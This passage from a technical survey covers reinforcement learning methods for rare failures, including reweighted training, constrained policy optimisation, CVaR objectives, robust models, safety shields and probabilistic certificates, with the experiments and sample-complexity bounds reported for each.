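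In one test, a three-jointed robot arm had to reach a target, with a small chance that a wall stood nearby. Paul and colleagues' method learned to avoid the wall in fewer than 200 simulations. Two policy-gradient methods solved the task without the wall, but with it they settled on poor solutions and did not recover in 10,000 simulations. One of them chose a position with a relatively high chance of hitting the wall.

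In another test, joint friction was uncertain, and too much force could break a joint. The researchers compared their policy with one optimised for the most likely friction level, testing both on 1,000 random levels.

| Policy | Average cost | Cost below 20 | Cost of 70 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings chosen by the algorithm | 19.8 | 61.3% | 0.2% |
| Settings drawn at random | 26.0 | None | 5.5% |
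| Most likely friction only | 28.8 | 67.1% | 4.2% |

The policy gave up some good results to avoid nearly all of the very bad ones, which lowered its average cost by 31%. However, with two severe outcomes in 1,000 tests, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate of such outcomes is below about 0.63%.

The rare events in these experiments were still fairly common. In a test with a six-legged robot, four of the legs each had a 10% chance of being shortened and a 5% chance of being missing, so nearly half of all robots would have had some damage. The rule that chooses settings could work poorly for far rarer events, because it weights uncertainty about each setting by how often that setting arises. Uncertainty about a setting that comes up once in a million episodes would therefore do little to make the rule select it.

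The method's computing time per update also grows with the cube of the number of simulations. Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues acknowledged in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Bayesian Optimisation and Quadrature* (2020) that existing convergence proofs do not cover the method. It suits a policy with a few parameters, such as three joint angles, much better than a large neural network.

Other work also suggests that methods without gradients can cope better with rare events. *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (2021) compares PPO, a common policy-gradient method, with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that tests whole policies and varies the best ones. They did about equally well when important events were always present, but PPO did worse as the events became rarer and CMA-ES did not. Those events were chances to earn a reward, though, so an agent that missed one got a low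 return. An agent that takes a risk and happens not to fail gets a high return.

### Choosing where episodes start

If a simulator can save and restore states, a learner can begin episodes in situations it handles badly. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, alternated between training and testing to find those situations. During training, their method stores states that are unfamiliar to the agent or whose values it predicts poorly. It then runs the current policy repeatedly from each stored state and estimates the regret:

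regret(s) = best performance seen near s − current performance from s

The best possible performance is unknown, so the method estimates it from the best result in earlier tests of similar states, or assumes a perfect score if no similar states have been tested. In one version, the next round of training starts more episodes from states with high regret. The better the agent does from its normal starting points, the more often training begins from stored states instead.

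Regret is a better guide than the failure rate alone because some failures are unavoidable. A car already sliding into a wall at full speed will crash whatever the agent does, so practising from there would teach the agent nothing.

Changing where episodes start is a milder intervention than changing how often gusts blow. The best action in a state depends on what can happen next, not on how the agent got there. A learner that stored a separate value for every state could therefore reach the same policy from any mixture of starts, provided it visited every state often enough. But a neural network shares its parameters among states, so in practice the mixture affects which situations it handles best.

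Gros and colleagues illustrated the method on a map of a simulated racetrack where the car's controls sometimes failed. Standard deep Q-learning, which always began at the starting line, reached the goal with probability 0.5. Go-Explore, an existing method that also restores earlier states, reached it with probability 0.65, and the new method with probability 0.74. An agent that fails about a quarter of the time is still far from highly reliable. If failures were much rarer, a few hundred test runs from each state would probably not include any.

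### Harder practice without correction

Many developers train on harder cases without correcting for the added difficulty. Uesato and colleagues did this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, training their driving agents on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test. They reported that this reduced the failure probability roughly 20-fold. The median agent still hit a wall about once in 1,000 episodes, so by this estimate it would have hit one about once in 50 without the harder tracks. The 20-fold figure comes from a brief remark in an appendix, since the paper was not about training agents.

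Nearly all the failures in training happened on tracks that could not occur in the test. Importance weights for the test distribution would have been zero for those failures, so they could not have corrected this training. The training helped anyway, presumably because learning to handle very sharp turns also helps with gentler ones.

The recorded demonstrations that cut the humanoid's failure rate about fourfold made up half of the data in every training update. They gave the learner more examples of competent standing but did not make falls more common.

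Making failures more frequent in training without correcting for it changes the objective. Suppose the risky action in the invented example crashed only once in 10 million episodes. Crashes would reduce the average return by 0.001, less than the 0.01 the action gains, so taking the risk would give the higher expected return. If a simulator made crashes 100 times as common and the learner did not use weights, the action would appear to reduce the average return by 0.09, and the learner would avoid it. This changes the objective in almost the same way as making the penalty 100 times larger, but the learner also encounters 100 times as many crashes.

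A designer who cares more about crashes than about small gains may be happy with that change. The change does the most harm when the agent cannot tell which situation it is in. A driver who can see a sharp bend can slow down for it and drive normally elsewhere, however many sharp bends there were in training. In the version of mountain car where the agent could not detect the rare landscape, it had to use one policy for both landscapes. The right compromise depends critically on how often each landscape occurs, as Ciosek and Whiteson noted, so training without weights would get it wrong.

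### Changing failures and imperfect simulators

The most useful training cases change as the agent improves. Once a robot arm has learned to avoid a nearby wall, moving the wall closer teaches it little, and its remaining failures may come from a sticking joint. Ciosek and Whiteson's algorithm adjusts its proposal after every episode, and Gros and colleagues repeat their tests at intervals. Paul and colleagues' model covers all policies, so simulations of old policies still help predict how new ones will perform. All three methods need some evidence of a new weakness before they can concentrate training on it.

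Uesato and colleagues suggested, but did not try, adding the failures found by their predictor to the training data, as researchers already did with image classifiers. An agent trained this way would need a new test, preferably with a different search method, because it would have learned to handle exactly the starts that the predictor finds.

Weighted training also depends on knowing the natural rates. If link failures are three times as common as η implies, Frank and colleagues' algorithm gives them about a third of the weight they should have, and running more episodes does not help. One way to handle uncertain conditions, as in the friction test, is to estimate a range of plausible values from earlier trials and train for the whole range.

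The simulator may also be wrong. In their 2020 article, Paul and colleagues added a version of their method that can run some trials on the real robot. Before each trial, the method compares how much a simulation and a real trial would each reduce uncertainty about real performance, and uses the simulator if it would be nearly as informative. Real trials require engineers to set up the rare condition on the machine, for example by disabling a motor to imitate a broken joint. This is feasible for a small robot but not for a motorway crash. Engineers must also have thought of the condition. If the simulator never reproduces a camera system's failure to distinguish a white trailer from the sky, no setting will produce a crash caused by that failure.

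## Changing the objective to constraints, tail risk or the worst case

Reweighted training still aims to maximize expected return. Many researchers have instead changed the objective so that an agent must keep failures below a limit or do well in its worst episodes. This lets a designer specify the desired behavior much more exactly, but it doesn't give the learner more failures to learn from.

### Four objectives

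In the table below, R is the return of an episode and C is its cost, a second total the designer defines separately from the reward. E[·] is an average over episodes, and q is the cutoff return for the worst fraction α of episodes.

| Objective | Formula | What a solution ensures |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost limit | Maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d | The average cost per episode is at most d |
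| Failure-probability limit | Maximise E[R] subject to p ≤ ε | At most a fraction ε of episodes fail |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | Maximise E[R, given R ≤ q] | The worst fraction α of episodes is as good as possible on average |
| Robust objective | Maximise the lowest E[R] over a set of models | The expected return is at least this high in every environment in the set |

A reinforcement learning problem with a limit on expected cost is called a constrained Markov decision process. If a failed episode costs 1 and any other episode costs 0, the expected cost is the failure probability p, so the first two objectives are the same. Uesato and colleagues described reliable training this way in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. An algorithm that limits expected cost could therefore limit failures if it can estimate p.

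The two objectives differ again if the algorithm discounts costs, as many do, because late failures then add little to the total. If every failure came at step 500 and γ were 0.99, a limit of one in a million on the discounted cost would allow about 150 failures per million episodes.

### Estimating a rare cost

Uesato and colleagues objected that existing constrained methods addressed "situations where costs are observed frequently" and were not designed for constraints that only rare events would violate. They also objected that these methods keep costs below a threshold instead of avoiding them entirely. The first objection is more serious, because a threshold can be as demanding as one failure in a million.

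The invented risky action, which returns 1.01 instead of 1 but leads to a crash once in 100,000 episodes, shows why. Suppose a crash now has a cost of 1 instead of reducing the return, and the limit is one crash in a million episodes. The best policy then takes the risk in a tenth of episodes. If the learner runs this policy in batches of 10,000 episodes, 99% of batches contain no crash and give an estimated cost of zero. Nearly all the others contain one crash and give an estimate of one in 10,000, which is 100 times the limit.

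A common way to enforce a constraint is to maximise R − νC, where ν is a penalty known as a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm adjusts the multiplier after each batch:

ν ← max(0, ν + k(ĉ − d))

Here ĉ is the estimated cost and k is a learning rate. In the example, the right value of ν is 1,000, because the expected penalty for the risk then equals the gain of 0.01.

If ν starts at zero, it stays there until the first crash. For one crash to raise it to about 1,000, the learning rate k must be about 10 million. Each batch without a crash then lowers ν by 10, so it returns to zero after about 100 batches, which is roughly how long the next crash takes to occur. A learning rate 100 times smaller would make ν steadier but slow to rise. Even if the agent always took the risk, ν would take about 11 million episodes, including some 110 crashes, to reach 1,000.

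The right multiplier would not solve the problem either. In a batch with no crashes, C is zero in every episode, so νC is zero for any ν. The policy update then depends only on the reward, which is higher when the agent takes the risk.

### Constrained policy optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, one of the methods that Uesato and colleagues had in mind. CPO computes a new multiplier for each update instead of adjusting the old one. It runs a batch of episodes and estimates how the reward and the cost would change with the policy's parameters. It then takes the step that most increases the reward, subject to the cost limit and to a cap on how far the new policy may diverge from the old one. If no step within that cap would meet the cost limit, it takes a recovery step chosen only to lower the cost. *Cantelli Constrained Policy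 Optimization* (2026) notes that the estimates come only from episodes of the current policy.

Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how badly one update can violate the constraint:

E[C] ≤ d + √(2D) γM / (1 − γ)²

M is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost. With D at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the second term is about 1,400M. Keeping that below one in a million would require M to be under one in a billion, even in states where the agent is about to crash. The proof also assumes exact averages. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) points out that CPO satisfies its constraints as the number of samples goes to infinity, but in practice tends to oscillate around the cost limit and overshoot it, partly because its cost estimates are noisy.

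With rare crashes, the result could be much worse than an oscillation. In the example, CPO estimates no cost for the risky action from a batch without a crash, so it takes the largest permitted step towards the risk. After a crash, the estimated cost is so far above the limit that CPO usually takes a recovery step, which is also as large as D permits. But even an agent that always took the risk would crash in fewer than one batch in ten. Steps towards the risk would outnumber steps away from it by about nine to one, and the agent would end up crashing nearly ten times as often as the limit allows. This assumes that CPO estimates costs from the current batch alone. An implementation that also learned to predict costs could retain some information from earlier crashes.

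CPO did well in its original experiments, where costs were common. In one task, simulated robots earned rewards for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region, so an agent that pursued only the reward would keep leaving the region. In the simpler tasks, CPO held the cost almost exactly at the limit. It also removed the need to guess a penalty. For a four-legged robot, a fixed penalty of 1 led to very high costs, while with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

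Achiam and colleagues also tried adding the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost, which makes a sparse cost smoother. As with intrinsic fear, the prediction model needs training data that includes some visits to unsafe states.

In theory, constrained learning can require a very large number of samples when the limit is this strict. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, review methods that find a policy within e of the best while every policy tried during learning meets the constraint. The number of samples grows as 1/e² for methods that learn a model of the environment, and as 1/e⁶ for an earlier method of their own that does not. If the same e applied to the failure probability, a limit of one in a million would require 10¹² samples at the first rate and 10³⁶ at the second, ignoring other factors. These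 bounds cover the worst case, however, and a rare cost that is always 0 or 1 varies much less than they allow for.

Ni and Kamgarpour reduce the number of real trials by first training on related tasks in a simulator, where violations do no harm. The agent starts the real task with a policy that satisfied the constraint in every simulated task, then gradually moves towards a better one. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies the constraint in all the tasks by a margin. If the limit is one failure in a million, that margin can be at most one in a million, because a failure rate cannot be below zero.

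Uesato and colleagues suggested extending constrained training with importance sampling, which could give better cost estimates. But the learner would need a new estimate whenever the policy had changed substantially. Their failure predictor needed 15,000 episodes for each estimate, so the humanoid's whole training run would have enough episodes for only about 18 estimates.

### The chance of reaching a threshold

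Farhi (2025), in *R2L*, proposed maximising the probability that the return reaches a chosen threshold b. The method adds one number to the state, the return the agent still needs. After a reward r, that number changes from b to (b − r)/γ. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning can then estimate the probability of reaching the threshold instead of the expected return. Farhi applied the method to choosing a route, aiming to arrive within a time budget instead of minimising the average travel time.

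If only failures fall below the threshold, maximising this probability is the same as minimising p. Suppose crashes again reduce the return and the threshold is 0.5. The safe action in the invented example then scores 1 and the risky action scores 0.99999. In a batch without a crash, every episode scores 1, so the batch favours neither action. This is an improvement on expected return, under which such a batch favours the risky action. Separating the two scores by two standard errors still takes about 4/p risky episodes, or 400,000, the same minimum that applied to very large penalties.

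A threshold on the return can also require progress, so a car that stays parked would score zero. But a crash and a late arrival count as equally bad if both returns fall below the threshold.

### The worst 5% of episodes

CVaR concentrates on bad outcomes without requiring the designer to define failure. Suppose α is 0.05 and an agent fails once in a million episodes. All its failures fall within the worst 5% of episodes, but they make up only one in 50,000 of those. The rest are ordinary poor episodes, such as slow laps or awkward starts.

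In the CVaR average, each failure has 20 times the weight it has in the expected return. This can change which policy is best. In the invented example, the crash penalty needed to make the risky action a bad choice falls from 1,000 to 50. But a batch of 10,000 episodes from an agent that fails once in a million still has a 99% chance of containing no failure, in which case the algorithm has no failure to give extra weight to.

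The standard policy-gradient method for CVaR takes the worst αN episodes in a batch of N and changes the probability of their actions in proportion to R − q, where R is the episode's return and q is the cutoff for the worst αN. Suppose a batch in the example has no crash and at least 5% of its episodes are safe. The worst 5% then all return 1, which is also the cutoff, so the gradient is zero. An ordinary policy gradient would have pushed the agent towards the risk. If fewer than 5% of the episodes in a crash-free batch are safe, the cutoff rises to 1.01. The safe episodes are then the worst in the batch, so the algorithm makes them even rarer.

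Choosing a much smaller α does not help. If α is below the failure probability p and all failures are equally bad, the worst α fraction of episodes consists entirely of failures. Reducing p from 10α to 2α would then leave the CVaR unchanged, so the objective would not reward the improvement. A batch must also contain at least 1/α episodes for its worst α fraction to include even one.

### Combining CVaR with changed sampling

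Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a CVaR learner can also fail to learn from its successes. In their test maze, the agent earned 16 points for reaching a target and lost one point per step, up to 32 points. The short path crossed a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard took 32 points on average. The short path had the higher average return, but the long path was better by CVaR at 5%.

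The standard method took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but it never used those episodes because none was among the worst 5%. In most updates, none of the worst episodes had reached the guard or the target, and all had the same return of −32, so the gradient was zero. Greenberg and colleagues proved that escape from such a plateau can be extremely unlikely. If a quarter of episodes share the lowest return and a batch has 400 episodes, the chance of escape within a million updates is below one in 10 million.

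Their algorithm starts by learning from all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst 5%, so it sees successful strategies early on. It also uses a version of the cross-entropy method to sample dangerous conditions more often, and corrects for this with importance weights. A fifth of the episodes still come from the natural distribution, in case the dangerous conditions change as the agent learns. In the maze, both techniques were necessary. The learner ignored the long path without the gradual narrowing, and preferred the short one without the changed sampling.

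They also trained a car to follow an erratic driver, with α at 0.01. Their algorithm reduced the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the two other methods, and the car kept a safer distance. The other driver braked hard with a probability of 0.002 at each of 20 decisions, so this happened in about 4% of episodes, which is far more common than one in a million.

The same approach would need changes for much rarer failures. Even if the sampler drew only from the worst 5% of episodes, failures with a natural probability of one in a million would make up only one episode in 50,000. A sampler aimed at failures could produce them far more often, but Greenberg and colleagues kept all weights between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability. If the sampler made a failure 1,000 times as common, its correct weight would be 1/1,000. Raising that to the minimum of 1/5 would count the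 failure 200 times too heavily. The method also works only for conditions that someone can control during training.

Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, trained a network to predict the mean and variance of the return. They calculated the CVaR from these by assuming that returns are normally distributed, so they did not have to count the worst episodes. In simulated left turns and motorway merges, a smaller α led to fewer collisions and slower manoeuvres. When they instead raised the collision penalty from 50 to 1,000, the agents became overly conservative and often did not attempt the manoeuvre.

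A bell curve describes rare disasters poorly. Always taking the risk in the invented example, with a crash penalty of 10,000, gives an average return of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 32. A bell curve with those values has a CVaR of about −64 at α = 0.05, where the true figure is −0.99, and about −140 at α = 0.00001, where the true figure is about −10,000. If no crash has occurred yet, the estimated variance is close to zero and the risk looks harmless.

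### Tail risk at every step

A designer can apply CVaR once, to the total return, or recursively, to the value of what follows each step. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, explain that the recursive form controls risk throughout an episode but may be too conservative. In the earlier five-step chain, where each step towards a crash had a probability of 0.1, CVaR of the total return at α = 0.05 treats the crash as having a probability of one in 5,000, which is 20 times its true probability. The recursive form treats each step towards the crash as certain, because 0.1 is greater than α, and therefore treats the crash itself as certain.

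For recursive CVaR, Mortensen and Talebi show that the number of samples needed grows as 1/α², even when the learner can query a simulator in any state. Lowering α from 0.05 to one in a million would therefore require 2.5 billion times as many samples.

They also prove that no fixed number of samples is enough for some risk measures. The lowest possible return is one such measure, because any transition with nonzero probability can change it. Deng and colleagues' bound for this objective is consistent with the proof because the bound grows without limit as the smallest transition probability approaches zero.

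### The worst model in a set

A robust objective protects against errors in the simulator. The designer specifies a set of models, usually all those within some distance of the simulator, and the learner maximises its expected return under the worst of them. If the real environment is in the set, the agent's true expected return is at least as high as that worst case. Neither a cost limit nor a large penalty offers this guarantee, but the guarantee depends on how the designer measures distance.

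Suppose one transition in the simulator leads to failure with probability one in a million. The table gives the highest probability of that failure under several common uncertainty sets. The last column gives the highest probability of a failure that never happens in the simulator.

| Set of models | Highest failure probability, if one in a million in the simulator | Highest failure probability, if zero in the simulator |
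|---|---|---|
| No outcome more than 20 times as likely | 1 in 50,000 | 0 |
| Chi-squared distance up to 0.01 | About 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence up to 0.01 | About 1 in 640 | 0 |
| Total variation distance up to 0.01 | About 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

The first set gives the same result as CVaR at α = 0.05, which is why researchers often describe CVaR as a kind of robustness. A distance of 0.01 means something different for each of the other measures, so the table does not show that one is safer than another. Of these sets, only the total variation set allows for failures that the simulator cannot produce, and only if the simulator contains the state they lead to.

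Errors also accumulate when the worst case applies separately at every step. Under the Kullback–Leibler set in the table, an agent facing that transition 100 times in an episode would have a worst-case failure probability of about 15%, compared with one in 10,000 in the simulator, and might reasonably choose not to move.

The choice of set also affects the number of samples needed. Wang and colleagues report that with total variation, the minimum number does not depend on p. With γ at 0.99 and a distance of 0.1, it is about ten times smaller than for ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. The learner does not need to observe a rare failure because the objective assumes that one transition in ten may lead to the worst state. For the same reason, reducing a failure probability from one in 10,000 to one in a million barely changes the objective.

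For Kullback–Leibler sets, the number of samples needed depends on p, the smallest transition probability, unless the sets are very small. When γ is 0.99, the sets allow a divergence of up to 1 and p is one in a million, Wang and colleagues' bounds imply a requirement between 10,000 and a million times that of ordinary reinforcement learning, again ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

Those results assume a simulator that can start from any state. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must reach each state by acting in the training environment. It measures difficulty by the ratio of how often an agent might visit a state after deployment to how often it visits that state in training. If a driving agent reaches an icy bend once in a million training episodes but might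 reach it once in a hundred trips after deployment, the ratio is 10,000. He and colleagues proved that the amount of training needed grows with this ratio, and that learning can become exponentially hard if the ratio has no limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent could safely ignore a state that rare because it would hardly affect the expected return.

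## Guarantees from models, shields and proofs

Engineers who know how a system works can sometimes rule out a failure without running any episodes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The valve lets in at most 2 litres a second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. Those three seconds add at most 6 litres. A controller that never opens the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres can therefore always close it before the tank overflows.

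This argument costs the same whether the target is one overflow in a thousand episodes or one in a billion, because it does not count episodes. Instead, it relies on facts about the valve. Guarantees based on a model all have this form:

p ≤ Pr(an assumption is false) + Pr(failure, if all the assumptions hold)

For the tank, the last term is zero, so all the remaining risk lies in the assumptions. Some can hold in one episode and fail in the next. For example, the valve might stick, or the gauge might give a wrong reading. Others, such as the limit of 2 litres a second, are permanently true or false, so their probability expresses how sure the engineers are of them.

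### A learned driver and a fixed planner

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a guarantee of this kind for self-driving cars, having concluded that a large enough accident penalty would make the return too variable to learn from. They split the policy into two parts:

π(s) = T(D(s))

D is a trained neural network that takes in the car's surroundings, s, and produces outputs called Desires. T is a conventional planning program that turns the Desires into a path without any learning.

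Their example was a double merge, in which cars arrive from two roads and many need to cross to the other side. The Desires were a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for every other car: give way to it, go ahead of it, or keep clear of it. The planner scored paths of ten points, a tenth of a second apart, by how well they matched the Desires. For example, a path scored worse under a "give way" label unless it reached the crossing point at least half a second after the other car.

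The planner then chose the best-scoring path that met hard constraints against leaving the road or coming close to another car's predicted position at about the same time. A poor choice of Desires might make the car slow or awkward but should not make it crash. The network could therefore learn about comfort and progress from ordinary rewards.

The driving policy learned first by imitating human drivers and then by policy-gradient updates in a simulator, where two groups of cars took turns learning. It broke each choice into small decisions, such as whether to change lane and whether to accelerate. For some of these decisions, it could learn from stretches of 20 to 30 steps instead of the full 250, which reduced the noise in its updates.

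The evidence for the design is thin. The test used the company's own simulator, planner and data, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues called it "a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment". They provided videos but no collision rate and no theorem about the planner. The constraints also rely on the car's perception and its predictions of other drivers being correct.

Another weakness is that the planned path lasts only one second. At 16 metres per second, the speed in the example, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs two seconds to stop. A path could therefore meet the constraints for that second and still end where a crash is unavoidable, unless the constraints also required enough room to stop.

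### Shields computed from a model

Alshiekh and colleagues' method computes in advance the states from which the agent can still stay safe. It uses them to build a shield, a component outside the learned policy that blocks unsafe actions.

The designer supplies two finite-state machines. One represents the safety rules and enters an error state when the agent breaks a rule. The other, called the abstraction, represents what the environment might do. It contains no probabilities and can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as how much energy the tank's heater uses. It must allow everything the real environment can do, and it may allow more.

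The algorithm combines the two machines and treats the result as a game. In each round the environment picks an observation l, and then the agent picks an action a. Starting with all the states in which no rule is broken, the algorithm removes any state where the environment has a move that leaves the agent no action leading back into the set. It repeats this until there is nothing left to remove. The states that remain form the winning region, W. In state g, the shield allows the actions

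{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

where δ gives the next state. For the tank, the combined game had 602 states.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that if the game starts in W and the environment stays within the abstraction, the agent always has an allowed action and never breaks a rule. The last term of the general formula for failure probability is then zero. They also proved that the shield blocks an action only when it has to, meaning that in some environment consistent with the abstraction, the action would lead to a nonzero chance of breaking a rule later, whatever the agent did next.

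The proof does not depend on the learned policy, so it holds even for an untrained agent. Retraining the agent doesn't invalidate it, whereas a count of episodes without failure would have to start again. The proof covers rare events as well as common ones, because the shield guards against every event in the abstraction as if it were certain to happen at the worst moment.

A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. If it replaces actions, the designer may penalise the agent for the unsafe choice or give it the reward that the replacement earned. Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training, because the agent may still choose unsafe actions.

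The researchers tested shields on robots in small grid worlds, a simulated car driving around a block, the tank, and the Atari submarine game Seaquest. Computing a shield took about two seconds or less when they reported the time. Shielded agents broke no rules in the grid, car and Seaquest tests, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In most tests, the shielded agents also learned faster.

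Seaquest was the most complex environment, but its shield used only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers it had collected. The shield required the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out and not to surface early without any divers. It did not have to model the enemies, and the agent could still lose to them.

### Shields that allow some risk

Guarding against everything that might happen can leave no safe actions. On a real road, another driver could swerve at any moment, so the winning region might contain little more than states where the car is parked well away from traffic. Later shields therefore allow an action if the resulting risk is below a limit θ. Calculating this risk requires the environment's transition probabilities.

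*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that designers seldom know these probabilities in practice, and replaces each one with a range. Its shield allows a policy exactly when that policy would be safe enough under the worst probabilities in those ranges. The ranges can come from data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates them from a fixed set of records and proves that, for an action a that the shield allows in state s,

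Pr(Q*(s, a) ≥ 1 − θ) ≥ 1 − δ

Q*(s, a) is the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state after taking action a in state s. The outer probability is over the recorded data, which may be misleading with probability at most δ. The same guarantee extends to policies that use only allowed actions, so their failure probability is at most δ + θ.

If the ranges are estimated from data, the number of samples needed again grows as 1/ε. Suppose the records contain N uses of an action in some state, and none led to disaster. By the rule of three, the 95% range for the probability of a transition to disaster still extends up to about 3/N. Getting that upper limit below one in a million takes about 3 million uses of that action in that state, unless the designer already knows that the transition cannot happen.

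*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the estimated model, the shield and the policy together while the agent learns. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) do not need a complete model. They train a network to estimate the probability that a whole sequence of actions will finish safely, using a safety score for each step. Training became considerably safer in their navigation tests. The network's output is an estimate, so a guarantee would also need a bound on its error.

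### Exploring with a learned model

A robot that learns in the real world has to avoid failures while its model is still poor. One solution is a simple backup controller that takes over when necessary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) points out that engineers then have to verify only the backup, which is much easier than verifying a large neural network.

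In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead require that every policy the robot tries is safe under many plausible models. They assume the next state is f(x, a) plus random noise, where f is unknown. They model f with a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ for every state x and action a.

The designer must provide an initial prediction of f, a measure of how smoothly the error in that prediction varies, and a limit B on the size of the error. The noise must follow a bell curve of known width. There must also be at least one policy that meets the cost limit with room to spare under every f consistent with these assumptions. Given all this, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true f stays within the bounds

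|f(x, a) − μ(x, a)| ≤ βσ(x, a)

for all states, actions and episodes at once. The factor β grows slowly as data accumulate.

The algorithm draws M possible versions of f at the start and clips them to these bounds as the bounds tighten. Before each episode, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted return whose expected cost is below the limit in all M versions. It also requires the episode to be informative enough, so the robot explores only when pursuing reward would teach it too little. If M is large enough, at least one version is probably within a small distance ζ of the true f everywhere. The researchers lower the cost limit slightly to allow for that distance, and prove that

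Pr(expected cost ≤ d in every episode) ≥ 1 − 2δ

If the cost records failures, then under the theorem p stays below d throughout learning. Making δ smaller requires only a small increase in M, because M grows logarithmically in 1/δ.

Making d very small is much harder. The allowance for inaccuracy is ζ√m T²/σ_w, where m is the number of state variables, T the number of steps and σ_w the width of the noise. It has to be smaller than d. With 100 steps and a limit of one failure in a million, ζ would have to be less than one ten-billionth of the noise. The number of versions required for a given ζ is approximately

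M ≈ ln(1/δ) × exp[m(B²/2 + φ(ζ))]

where φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. Suppose that B is 2, φ is only 3 and δ is 0.05. A system with two state variables then needs about 66,000 versions of f, and a system with 45 needs about 10⁹⁸. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement can be large, and report that far fewer versions were enough in practice.

In their tests on a simulated pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, the method kept the estimated cost within the limit throughout training in all five runs. When they applied the limit only to the average prediction, the agent exceeded it in both tasks. They also trained a real remote-controlled race car to drive around an obstacle. The input had 45 dimensions, and a set of neural networks replaced the Gaussian process, so the theorem did not cover this test. The car stayed within its cost limit, but they ran the experiment only three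 times. In all these tests, "safe" means that the average cost over some trial runs was low enough. Such an average would not reveal a failure that happens once in a million episodes.

### Certificates

Another kind of proof uses a certificate, which is a function V that gives every state a number, roughly indicating how much danger the agent is in. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, trained a neural network to act as the certificate. The agent's task was to reach a target region without entering an unsafe one. To show that it fails with probability at most ε, V must meet four conditions:

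- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/ε in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/ε, the next step lowers V on average by at least some fixed amount.

If such a function exists, then from every starting state

Pr(the agent reaches the target without entering an unsafe state) ≥ 1 − ε

To prove this, suppose that V reaches 1/ε with probability q, and stop the episode if it does. Since V is never negative, its average is then at least q/ε. But V falls on average, so its average cannot exceed its starting value, which is at most 1. Therefore q is at most ε. The agent also cannot stay outside the target forever, because V's average would keep falling and eventually drop below zero, which is impossible.

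Žikelić and colleagues used two programs in a loop, a learner and a verifier. The learner adjusts the policy and V together. The verifier checks the conditions on a grid of states and returns any points where they fail, so that the learner can correct the failures. To cover the states between grid points, the verifier tightens the last condition, requiring V to fall by more than τK, where τ is the grid spacing and K limits how quickly the quantities can change between neighbouring points.

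The theorem requires no episodes, but checking it on an evenly spaced grid takes many more points as ε shrinks. V must rise from 1 at the start to 1/ε at the edge of the unsafe region. If the two are a distance D apart, V has a slope of at least about 1/(εD) somewhere, and K is at least as large. V cannot fall by more than 1 from a starting state, so τK must be below 1 and the spacing must be below about εD. For ε at one in a million, a grid over a square of side D would need about a trillion points. Each further state variable would multiply that by a million.

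The researchers proved success probabilities of 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for a task with two obstacles, with a time limit of three hours. These are lower bounds, so the agents may have been much more reliable. About 45 episodes without a failure would be enough to show with 95% confidence that a failure probability is below the 6.7% proved in the best case. The certificate is stronger than such a test in other ways, because it covers every starting state separately, holds for an unlimited time and cannot be obtained by luck.

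Later work has reduced the computation needed for checking. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) uses the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14 for a target of one in a million. It also refines the grid only where that would help. It reports probability bounds "orders of magnitude higher" than before. This presumably refers to a smaller failure probability, since a success rate of 90% cannot rise tenfold. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the approach to systems that change continuously, again with a pendulum as an example.

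A poor policy can also prevent certification. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) observes that existing neural-network policies often fail to reach high success probabilities, and therefore trains the policy and certificate together. Žikelić and colleagues had seen the same problem with three poorly trained policies. They could not certify any of the three as it stood, but they certified two by continuing to train the policy along with the certificate. Network size is another obstacle. According to *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026), certificates that do not change with time need large networks, while current verification methods can handle only simple ones.

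### When the assumptions fail

The table shows what each approach takes for granted and what it ensures in return.

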